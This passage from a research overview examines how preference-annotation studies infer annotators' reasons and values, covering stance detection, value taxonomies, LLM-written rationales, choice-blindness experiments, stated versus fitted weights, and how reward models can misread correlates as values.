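| Both are equally good | 62% | 38% |

A supporter's log-odds of choosing the supporting answer are 2 in the first row and −1 in the second. Averaging the two cancels out the effect of quality and leaves the effect of stance, 0.5. For an opponent, the average is −0.5.

The researcher would also need many pairs. When the answers are equally good, each choice of the supporting answer adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the annotator is a supporter, and each choice of the opposing answer subtracts 0.5. Starting from even odds, the researcher can be 95% confident once the annotator has chosen the supporting answer six more times than the opposing one. A supporter would need about 25 pairs on average to reach that lead. Even in Community Alignment, few annotators are likely to have made that many comparisons on one policy.

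Matching the answers is difficult because wording can imply a stance. Chalkidis found that people read questions about the "severity" of climate change as endorsing the view that it is severe, though the questions were meant to be neutral. A researcher could ask people on both sides of the issue to rate the answers for clarity and accuracy, and vary the arguments from pair to pair so that no single phrase decides the result.

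Even then, the data would show only that the annotator favours answers that support the tax. A paid worker might be following instructions to prefer the position of most economists. Another annotator might think that a public chatbot should defend government policy, whatever their own opinion of it. Ruling out such explanations would again take evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a survey answer.

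### Beliefs and values behind the same stance

Suppose two annotators, Mei and Tom, really do oppose the carbon tax. Mei cares a great deal about cutting emissions but doubts that the tax would do it. Tom expects the tax to work but doesn't much mind whether emissions fall. Each weighs the tax by its expected utility:

expected utility = chance that it works × value of cutting emissions − cost

| | Mei | Tom |
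|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tax works | 20% | 80% |
| Value of cutting emissions | 10 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the tax | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2 | 0.8 × 2.5 − 4 = −2 |

If having no tax has a utility of 0 and these utilities serve as the scores of the two answers, Mei and Tom each choose the answer recommending the tax 12% of the time, as would anyone else with the same cost whose belief and value multiply to 2. More comparisons between this tax and no tax would measure the −2 more precisely but wouldn't separate belief from value. A stance detector can't distinguish Mei from Tom either, because "against" is the right label for both.

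Separating values from beliefs requires a comparison that changes the belief and leaves the value alone. For example, the prompt could ask about a tax that is certain to cut emissions by the same amount at the same cost. Mei's expected utility becomes 10 − 4 = 6, and she now chooses the tax almost every time. Tom's becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and he still chooses it only 18% of the time. This works only if both annotators believe the tax is certain to work, and someone who distrusts such taxes may doubt this one whatever the prompt says. The researcher could also ask Mei and Tom directly how likely they think the tax is to work.

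The distinction affects what a developer does next. Good evidence that carbon taxes work could change Mei's mind, but a developer couldn't tell this from a profile that listed her as indifferent to climate change. The same evidence probably wouldn't change Tom's mind, because he already accepts it. Omar's reasons are also uncertain. He might reject a response that criticizes rent control because he thinks the criticism is false, or because he accepts it but cares more about current tenants than future ones.

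### Labelling the values in a dataset

Some researchers look for values in the texts themselves. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of seven groups of values from articles in nine journals of philosophy, ethics and related fields. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF.

| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
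| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Before the main round, all five had labelled the same 200 texts, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and to two other datasets. Information seeking and wisdom were the most common values overall, and justice and rights were the least common in all three datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct.

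The results describe what the conversations are about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about which branch of the US military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge. In both cases, an annotator could have chosen the response because it was accurate or easy to read. A response can also receive a label without upholding that value. The researchers filed one chosen response under civility and tolerance even though it suggests a demeaning new name for women, in answer to a request to make society worse for them.

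Chosen and rejected texts received nearly the same labels, although we might expect them to differ if the labels captured what annotators valued. The classifier assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.8% of chosen texts and 33.7% of rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.8% of each. One explanation is that the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair usually share the whole conversation up to the last response. This is simpler than supposing that annotators favoured justice in some pairs and rejected it equally often in others. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text) of each text, so in long conversations it may never have reached the response that the annotator was judging.

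An audit of this kind can reveal gaps in a dataset. Because so few of the conversations are about rights, a reward model gets little training in judging answers on the subject. The audit doesn't show whether the annotators care about rights, which would require evidence about the annotators themselves.

### Rationales written from psychological theories

Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, do attach values to individual choices, by having a language model write the explanations. Their data come from Community Alignment, which records participants' ethnicity, age, gender, education and politics. The explaining model receives these details, the question, one of the two responses and whether the participant chose or rejected it. It then writes four to six steps of reasoning in terms of each of five theories:

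- **personality:** traits such as openness and conscientiousness;
- **culture:** national tendencies such as individualism;
- **values:** priorities such as tradition or concern for others;
- **beliefs about the world:** for example, that it is safe or dangerous;
- **moral foundations:** intuitions about matters such as fairness and authority.

Dey and colleagues use these rationales to train a separate language model for each of five countries. Each rationale comes before the response in the training text, but the training loss covers only the response. They chose this because several rationales are equally plausible for any one choice, and they didn't want the model to memorise an arbitrary one. They describe the rationales as plausible explanations and "not inferred ground truths".

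They tested the models by comparing simulated answers with real people's answers to surveys on personality, values and morality, and with descriptions of cultural norms. The table shows the average match on a scale from 0 to 1. "Generic" rationales explain the choice without using any of the five theories.

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained without rationales | Generic rationales | PALMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
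| United States | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

PALMs also predicted 66.9% of choices on a benchmark of personal preferences, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and a leading general reward model each predicted about 64.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The gain was larger on questions about society, such as religion, law and politics.

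The rationales are therefore useful training material, and the theories add something that generic explanations lack. But the participants may not have chosen for the reasons given. The explaining model works from demographic details, so its rationales may carry general knowledge about Italians or Brazilians, which would help to match national surveys even if every explanation of an individual choice were wrong. Given Ruth's age, education and politics, but not the fact that she was on her phone, the model would have to explain her short answer through her personality and moral intuitions.

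Dey and colleagues had two people who knew the theories check the rationales for 50 comparisons. The raters scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for how well it used its theory and connected it to the participant's profile. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.61 for values to 0.71 for moral foundations. So two informed readers can broadly agree on whether a text applies a theory well. But a rationale could earn a 5 from both raters and still be false, because neither had any information about why the participant made that choice.

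### Adding people's own explanations

Liscio and colleagues had data on both people's choices and their stated reasons. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its future energy policy. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as leaving the matter to the market or having the municipality take the lead, and could write a reason for each allocation. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 reasons. Coders marked the values mentioned in each reason, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

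The simplest method uses only the points. It links an option to a value if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option, across all participants, mention the value. A person's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to the options linked to it. Suppose someone gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cooperation is linked to four of the options, which received 80 points in total, so the person's score for cooperation is 80. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six, so everyone's score for it is 100, however they divide their points.

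The researchers use the written reasons to adjust the links for each person. Suppose this participant gave 30 points to the market option and mentioned only cooperation as the reason. One of the methods assumes that cost-effectiveness, which ranked higher but went unmentioned, played no part in that allocation. It removes the link between cost-effectiveness and the market option for this participant, so cost-effectiveness drops to 70 and cooperation comes first with 80.

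The assumption comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people who value something treat it as relevant when they deliberate. Liscio and colleagues infer that the value should appear in the reasons people give. This is plausible for a considered decision about energy policy, but people also leave out what they take for granted. A thrifty resident might write about cooperation and not mention money, because it seems obvious that nobody wants to waste it.

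To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' allocations and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combination of points and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as points alone. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination, so most of the improvement came from what people wrote. However, the test favours methods that use the reasons, because the evaluators had read them too.

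The two evaluators often disagreed about how a person ranked two values, even though they had that person's choices and written reasons. They gave the same answer in only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged (45%).

Written reasons could also help distinguish Mei's objection, "it won't work", from Tom's, "it isn't worth the money". The Dutch coders recorded only values, so their labels would leave out Mei's belief.

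Liscio and colleagues also propose asking participants to confirm or correct the values inferred from their reasons, starting with the participants whose points and reasons conflict most. They simulated this by revealing the coders' labels in that order, and the estimates improved no faster than with participants picked at random. The survey was already over, so none of the participants saw the values attributed to them. The researchers say consulting the participants would be the most effective check.

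## Testing inferred reasons against annotators' own accounts

Researchers have checked inferred reasons with people in three ways. Some compare the inference with an explanation the annotator wrote when choosing, before seeing any inference. Some show the annotator the inference and ask for approval or a correction. Others ask other people whether the inference is plausible. A method can score almost perfectly with other people but much lower against annotators' own accounts, so a success rate means little without knowing who judged the inferences.

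### What outsiders can judge

*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to explain why responses suited particular users. Given a user's history, a new request and a response that fitted the user, the model generated one or more reasons, each with a psychological theory and supporting evidence. For example, one user's earlier reviews described replacing cheap cookware with professional equipment. The model attributed a toaster review's fit with this user to an "upgrade mindset" and cited cognitive consistency theory.

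Two graduate students checked the model's output for 200 randomly chosen cases. A case passed if the record supported the reasons, the theories were real and correctly applied, and the explanations were coherent. The students judged 98% of cases valid and rarely disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.85).

The students read the same record as the model and had no access to the user. They could catch an invented preference or a misused theory, but they couldn't tell a true reason from a false one that fitted the record equally well. The raters who scored the PALMs rationales had the same problem. Suppose Omar had often asked a chatbot to be brief. His record would then strongly support "prefers concise answers" as the explanation for his choice on rent control, and both students should pass it, even though he chose the short answer because it left out the criticism.

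Su and colleagues also tested their procedure against people's own reasons, using data from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 1,058 people used a chatbot for tasks of their choice and privately noted, as they chatted, why they sent their messages and how they reacted to the replies. Su and colleagues' model inferred the reason for a message in 1,000 conversations, and an LLM judge compared each inference with the user's note. The inference captured the core of the reason in 60.9% of cases, including 26.5% in which it matched the reason fully. Part of the drop from 98% may come from the change of task, since explaining why someone sent a message differs from explaining why a response suits them.

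The 60.9% also needs a baseline, because a message often reveals the user's reason. Jin and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how fully each message already covered that reason, and the average was 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. Su and colleagues' inferences averaged 3.65 on a similar scale with a different judge, so a method that only restated the message might have come close. In Jin and colleagues' own test, three frontier models averaged only 2.93. The two tests used different models, prompts and judges, any of which could explain the gap.

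The models were worse at inferring users' reactions to replies, which are closer to what annotators judge. They averaged 2.54, even though they could usually see the user's next message. In one example, a user preparing for a trip gets a standard checklist and privately finds it generic because it ignores the conference they are travelling to, but their next message only asks for a structured breakdown.

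The private notes help predict users' later behaviour. When Jin and colleagues gave the models a user's notes, the similarity between the predicted and actual next message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. But they warn that writing notes may sharpen or polarise a user's reasoning, and that people can note only the reasons they are conscious of.

### Explanations written by annotators

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check WIMHF, which had found its features without them. For 5,000 random pairs, an LLM judge decided whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the pair's active features, the four or so on which the two responses clearly differ.

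At least one feature matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. Inactive features barely distinguish the two responses, so they presumably match this often because many explanations and feature descriptions are general. For example, "It gives better ideas" could match a feature about concrete suggestions in almost any pair.

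The baseline suggests that some of the 60.4% are accidental matches. If the judge finds an accidental match in a third of explanations whatever the features, only about 41% have a real one (0.406 + 0.594 × 0.333 ≈ 0.604). If the four features match independently, each active feature matches about 21% of explanations and each inactive one about 10%. Annotators therefore don't mention most of the differences that WIMHF detects in a pair.

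Using an LLM judge adds another uncertainty. The judge's strictness would shift both percentages in the same direction, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. But the judge could also create part of the gap. If two responses about holidays differ in how much they discuss sustainability, the judge may match that feature to any explanation that mentions the environment, even if the annotator wrote that they didn't care about it.

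A more basic limit is that WIMHF derives the active features from the responses alone, so a match shows only that the annotator mentioned a real difference between them. Someone who chose the other response, or an outsider asked to describe the pair, might well have mentioned the same difference. A harder baseline would compare the features with explanations that other people wrote for the same pair. Researchers could also check whether the features with the largest weights in an annotator's choices are the ones that annotator mentions most often.

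The annotators' explanations that matched no feature don't prove WIMHF wrong. Movva and colleagues point out that many are brief or noisy and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. Every feature matched some explanations, from 32 for the least frequently matched feature to 866 for the most.

A single explanation also reveals little about the person who wrote it, because it mostly reflects the item. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. With the influence of the sentences reduced, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same annotator, it was right 96.4% of the time. Habits thus become visible over many items. Some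 of them concern writing style, such as the length of explanations, so even a reliable profile may describe how a person writes and leave out their reasons for choosing a label.

The timing of the explanation matters too. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared pairs of app screens. Later, 13 of them explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly, producing 1,378 explanations. Their reasons often conflicted, with some praising dark, saturated colours and others light, neutral ones. But each designer saw their earlier choice while writing, so they could have remembered why they made it or looked at the chosen screen again and described what was good about it. The text would probably read the same either way.

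### Showing people the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people respond to inferences immediately after each choice. In their system, weights to words, a language model gives reasons for choosing between options, some similar and some very different, and derives named dimensions from those reasons. Each dimension has a description of both ends, and one for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private". The system locates each dimension in the options' embeddings by first having a language model judge which of two options scores higher on it, or whether the difference is negligible. A Bradley–Terry model converts these judgements into a score for every option, and a regression finds the direction that best predicts the scores.

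These steps use no human choices, so the dimensions represent a language model's idea of what might matter to people. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and tests published in advance, using ten dimensions in each. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films they would like to watch.

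The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group only made choices. The other two also saw inferences about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most. Someone who picked *The Color Purple* over the parody *Meet the Spartans*, for example, might see the inference that they love highly emotional films. The second group could affirm or remove each inference. In the third, the system selected one of five levels, from "skip" to "love", and participants could change it. Participants in the second and third groups therefore reacted to suggestions and never stated a reason from scratch.

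To combine the choices with this feedback, the system finds the weights θ that minimise

penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − feedback|²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the average of the feedback. If a dimension came up four times, and the person once affirmed an inference worth 2 and removed it the other three times, the average would be 0.5. Setting μ to zero ignores the feedback.

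The table shows how much each step changed prediction accuracy, in percentage points. The system predicted each of a person's choices from their other choices. The right-hand columns show how much participants preferred a summary of their tastes that used their feedback to one that didn't. They are on a six-point scale, and positive values favour the summary with feedback.

| Change | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, films |
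|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Ten random directions are a weak baseline, because in an embedding of 4,096 numbers they miss most of what distinguishes two films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named dimensions with the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, giving the dimensions human meanings did not reduce accuracy, but the result gives little reason to think that these dimensions are the considerations people had in mind.

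The gains from feedback are better evidence about the participants, because only the feedback changed. With dilemmas, people's reactions to inferences about some of their choices helped to predict their other choices, so the reactions contained information that the choices alone had not supplied. The benefit shrank as the system was given more choices.

With films, accuracy did not improve when participants affirmed and removed inferences (the change of −0.7 is not statistically significant), yet they clearly preferred the resulting summaries. One likely explanation is that the summaries repeated what they had just affirmed. Somebody who affirms "loves emotional depth" several times will recognise a summary that puts emotional depth first, whether or not emotional depth guides their choice of film. Participants may also have been describing the viewer they would like to be. The researchers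 calculated accuracy after tuning the strength of the feedback, while participants judged summaries made with a fixed setting. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the tuning should have favoured the feedback.

An annotator's approval of an inferred reason is weak evidence on its own that the reason is right. Nearly half of SynthesizeMe's personas matched the statements of randomly chosen strangers, so people might approve many descriptions written for somebody else. Researchers could measure this by also showing participants inferences drawn from other people's choices and counting how often they approve them.

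### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

The tests so far treat the annotator's account as the standard, but in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts their best-known experiment, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences in the stockings that did not exist.

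In 2005, Petter Johansson and co-authors asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected in 13% of these trials. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu adapted the experiment to preference annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, workers saw a new page with only the response they had selected and had to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that identified it as the worker's selection. The page had no A or B labels, so workers had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

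They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. The unreported cases were indistinguishable from ordinary justifications in length and timing. Language models classified what the workers had written:

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Content from the response the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
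| Content from the rejected response on the screen | 21.0% |
| General praise that could apply to either | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure is easy to overinterpret, because only about a fifth of the justifications described the merits of the rejected response. Among the unreported swaps whose justification could be traced to one of the responses, 62% of the justifications were based on the response the worker had originally chosen, even though the other response was in front of them. Those workers may have remembered their reasons without looking closely at the page.

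The workers' preferences may also have been weak. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance, which suggests that many pairs were close calls or that the workers took little care. A worker with almost no preference would have little to remember. According to Wu, people notice 33–50% of swaps when the subject is their own moral attitudes. The sample is small, professional annotators may behave differently, and many annotation tools keep both responses on screen.

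People sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. Nine of Wu's workers raised no objection during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested for unreported noticing by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between photographs or faces, and on 8 of 30 trials the computer returned the rejected image. Pupils widened on the manipulated trials whether or not participants said anything, and participants had often noticed swaps they didn't report. They missed fewer swaps when the images differed more.

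Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are often reluctant to report a mismatch, perhaps because they suspect that they pressed the wrong key or don't want to challenge the experimenter. The pupil data don't fully establish this, since a pupil may react to an unexpected image before the person is aware of it, and only 11 people in the first experiment had trials that they reported neither during the task nor later. But if annotators can notice a swap and still write a justification, the justification doesn't prove that they have forgotten their reasons, though researchers also can't take every fluent justification at face value.

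The stockings are the more troubling case for inferring reasons, because the shoppers' choices were their own and none of them would have listed the cause. An annotator who tends to pick the response on the left would similarly explain the choice by that response's qualities. This fits Dietrich and List's hypothesis that people know less about how the situation influenced them than about which properties they attended to.

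### Stated weights and fitted weights

Psychologists can also check what people say against what they do with a technique called policy capturing. A person judges many cases that vary on listed attributes, and a regression estimates how much weight each attribute carried. The researcher can then compare these weights with the ones the person states.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, describe earlier results on multi-attribute choices as mixed and criticise their methods. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but many people use shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or counting how many attributes favour each option, regardless of by how much. If an annotator simply picks the shorter answer, a model in which large differences in length matter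 more than small ones will fit their choices poorly, so a mismatch between the model and the annotator's own account could be due to an error in the model.

Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several possible decision methods to each person's choices. Participants made 100 choices, either between rental homes or between films, using a table that listed nine attributes for each option. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers correlated each person's nine stated weights with the nine fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear match. Only 40% of participants used the method that the older studies had assumed everyone used.

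Another group of participants acted as observers. Each observer saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to state that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
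| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | – | about 0.32 |
| Identified their whole method correctly (chance 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights well, though most got at least part of their method wrong. How well they knew their weights surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the study on homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

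The observers are the most useful part of the design for studying annotators, because they infer weights from choices, as a reward model or a language model that writes personas does. Observers did fairly well on homes, so people may infer some of what they say about themselves from their own behaviour. But the people who had made the choices did better, even without a bonus, so their reports contained something the observers could not work out from the record.

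Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, but they acknowledge that people may have relied on memories of earlier choices or on private theories about themselves. For a researcher who wants to know the weights, the accuracy of the knowledge matters more than its source.

Several features of the task made it easier for participants to know and report their own reasons. The table named every attribute that could matter, whereas an annotator has to notice that an answer is slanted or vague. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. Participants also had little reason to hide why they preferred one imaginary rental home to another. Morris and colleagues note that people may be motivated to ignore or conceal what influences their social choices, and the same could be true of annotators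 judging an answer on immigration.

These results are compatible with choice blindness. Morris and colleagues' participants reported on a pattern across 100 choices among clearly different options, while Wu's workers justified single choices that were often close. *People confabulate with high confidence* similarly proposes that people invent confident explanations when they have weak internal evidence for a decision, but can otherwise have reasonable access to what drives it. We should therefore expect annotators to be most reliable about strong, repeated preferences for qualities they can name, such as brevity, and least reliable about near-ties and influences such as position.

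### Reading agreement and disagreement

A match between an inferred reason and a stated one is good evidence that the annotator would cite that reason. Whether the match also shows that the reason caused the choice depends on how often annotators cite that reason when it wasn't the cause. Suppose 70% of annotators who choose an answer for its clarity cite clarity, but so do 35% of those who choose for other reasons. If we start with a 50% probability that clarity was the cause, hearing "it was clearer" raises it only to 67%.

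Unusual or awkward reasons work differently. Suppose 10% of annotators choose an answer because it leaves out the case against rent control. Of these, 30% admit it, while only 2% of the other annotators claim the same reason. If an annotator gives this reason, the probability that it is true rises from 10% to about 63%. If an annotator doesn't, the probability falls only to about 7%, because most people with this reason don't admit it. Omar's silence about politics is therefore only weak evidence against a method that infers a political reason, although the method would gain strong support if he said politics influenced his choice.

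An inferred reason can also match the annotator's account because both come from the same common explanations of why people like things. Language models are trained on many of these explanations, and annotators fall back on them when they aren't sure of their own motives. The model and the annotator might then both attribute a choice to clarity when the annotator actually picked the response because it was on the left. A study could check for this with observers like those in Morris and colleagues' study. If an outsider who sees only the pair and the choice matches the method as often as the annotator does, the agreement reflects common assumptions about such choices.

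When an inferred reason disagrees with the annotator's own account, the method may be at fault even if it predicts well. In the dataset where short answers always favoured rent control, a standard penalty gave Ruth equal weights on brevity and on support for rent control. If she said that she cared only about length, she would be right and the fitted weights wrong. In other cases the annotator doesn't know why they chose as they did or prefers not to say. The two accounts may also be compatible. If a designer says that a screen "looks more professional" and the method finds a preference for generous spacing, both could describe the same reason at different levels of detail, but an LLM judge might still mark them as a mismatch.

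### A stronger test

A better test would make the stated and the inferred reason compete to predict behaviour. The following design combines procedures that researchers have so far mostly used separately:

1. Annotators choose between two responses and write down their reason at once, with both responses still on screen. A second group, assigned at random, makes the same choices without giving reasons, to reveal whether asking for reasons changes what people choose.
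2. The method infers each annotator's reasons from the choices alone. The researchers fix these inferences before anyone compares them with the written reasons.
3. The researchers look for new pairs on which the two accounts predict different choices, and the annotator judges them.
4. The annotator also judges edited pairs, in which one of the disputed features changes and the rest stays as constant as possible.
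5. Only at the end does the annotator see the inferred reasons, mixed with reasons inferred for other people, and mark the ones that apply.

Suppose Omar writes that he chose the short answer because it was clearer and quicker to read, while the method infers that he favours answers that support rent control. Pairs on which both accounts predict the same choice can't show which is better, so the test needs new pairs in which the short answer criticises rent control and the long one supports it. If his stated reason gives him an 80% chance of choosing the short answer and the inferred one gives him 20%, each choice multiplies the odds by four in favour of the account that predicted it. Starting from even odds, an account that has correctly predicted three more choices than the other is more than 98% likely to be the better predictor. Reaching that lead takes about five such pairs on average.

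The inferred feature could still improve prediction only because it tends to occur with a third feature, so the design includes edited pairs. The researchers could lengthen the short answer without changing its stance and, in a separate edit, replace some of its support for rent control with criticism without changing its length.

| Lengthening the short answer changes his choice | Adding criticism changes his choice | Likeliest interpretation |
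|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | His written reason was right and the inference was wrong |
| No | Yes | The inference was right and his written reason was wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Both features matter, and each account is incomplete |
| No | No | Something else decided the choice, or he has no settled preference |

Each row would need several edited pairs, since people often change their answers when they repeat a comparison. The edits could also draw Omar's attention to a feature he had overlooked the first time, so his original choices should show some sign of the same pattern.

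Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Morris and colleagues varied the attributes of imaginary homes in a controlled way and collected people's own accounts. Such control is easier with a table of nine attributes than with a chatbot's answer, where changing the stance usually changes the wording and evidence too. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether people's corrections predicted their other choices, but their participants never wrote a reason before seeing the system's suggestions.

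The order of the steps matters because the last one can help to distinguish an annotator who doesn't know a reason from one who doesn't volunteer it. If the edited pairs show that criticism of rent control drives Omar's choices, and he then picks that reason out from the strangers' reasons, he probably already knew it or recognised it once he saw it in words. If he rejects it, the researchers have good evidence of a cause that he would not cite, and they should not report it as his own explanation.

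## Attributing reasons that people do not hold

Most preference datasets contain neither edited pairs nor self-reports, so nothing in them would expose a wrong inference about an annotator. An imputed reason is any reason that a method attributes to someone, whether or not they hold it. The attribution is false if the person doesn't hold the reason in the sense claimed. Omar's first choice was the shorter answer, but brevity didn't cause that choice, and he doesn't value concision. An analyst could correctly report that he chose the shorter answer, but would be wrong to infer that he values concise answers.

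### A correlate read as a value

In the Community Alignment data, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, with length held fixed. Movva and colleagues doubt that this means the annotators don't care about the environment, because 75% of them place themselves at the political centre or on the left. In the pairs the researchers read, sustainability seemed to have little to do with the user's request, so an annotator who cares about the environment could still have rejected such responses. For example, one user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response recommended a classic tuxedo, and the rejected one urged the user to rent or buy second-hand. In another pair, a beginner asked how to build a website, and the rejected response started with hosting companies that run on renewable energy.

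The examples are better evidence than the politics, since many centrists may be indifferent to the environment. Attitudes probably play some part too, because the size of the effect varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, whereas an irrelevant digression should annoy everyone about equally. A committed environmentalist might forgive this particular digression more easily, though. One annotator mentioned sustainable ingredients when explaining why they preferred a response about a paella restaurant in Barcelona.

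A reward model can make the same mistake as the analyst. Suppose annotators choose the response about sustainability 27% of the time when the topic is irrelevant (a score gap of −1) and 73% of the time when it is relevant (a gap of 1). If the topic is irrelevant in 87% of the pairs where it comes up, the response wins

0.87 × 27% + 0.13 × 73% ≈ 33%

of the time overall, which is about what a 34-point effect implies. A model that learns one fixed weight for sustainability will set it at about −0.7, the log-odds of 33%.

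Now a user asks how to heat a house with lower emissions. One answer compares the emissions of heat pumps and gas boilers, and the other compares only their prices. Annotators would choose the answer about emissions 73% of the time, but the model predicts 33%. A developer who used this model to train a chatbot would teach it to leave emissions out of answers to people who asked about them.

Real reward models also take the prompt as input, so given enough examples, they could learn that sustainability matters to some questions and not to others. Sustainability comes up in 13% of the pairs in Community Alignment, so in this example it would be relevant in less than 2% of the dataset. Movva and colleagues warned developers about the risk but did not measure how a reward model trained on these data treats environmental questions.

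### Answers without a settled preference

Annotators sometimes have no reason for their answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to annotation and sort annotators' answers into four categories. They illustrate the categories with ratings out of 100 from PRISM, where one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once.

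| Category | What happens | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
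| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or the response | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be firm | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers found 44 such cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings. The researchers assigned the categories themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. Under that criterion, greetings, thanks and similar messages were likely to count as non-attitudes, as all 18 inconsistent ratings of them did. PRISM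 participants saw several responses together, so the same greeting might score 50 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a garbled one.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a preference is real. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or ask other questions that involve the same value. They applied the rewording test to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

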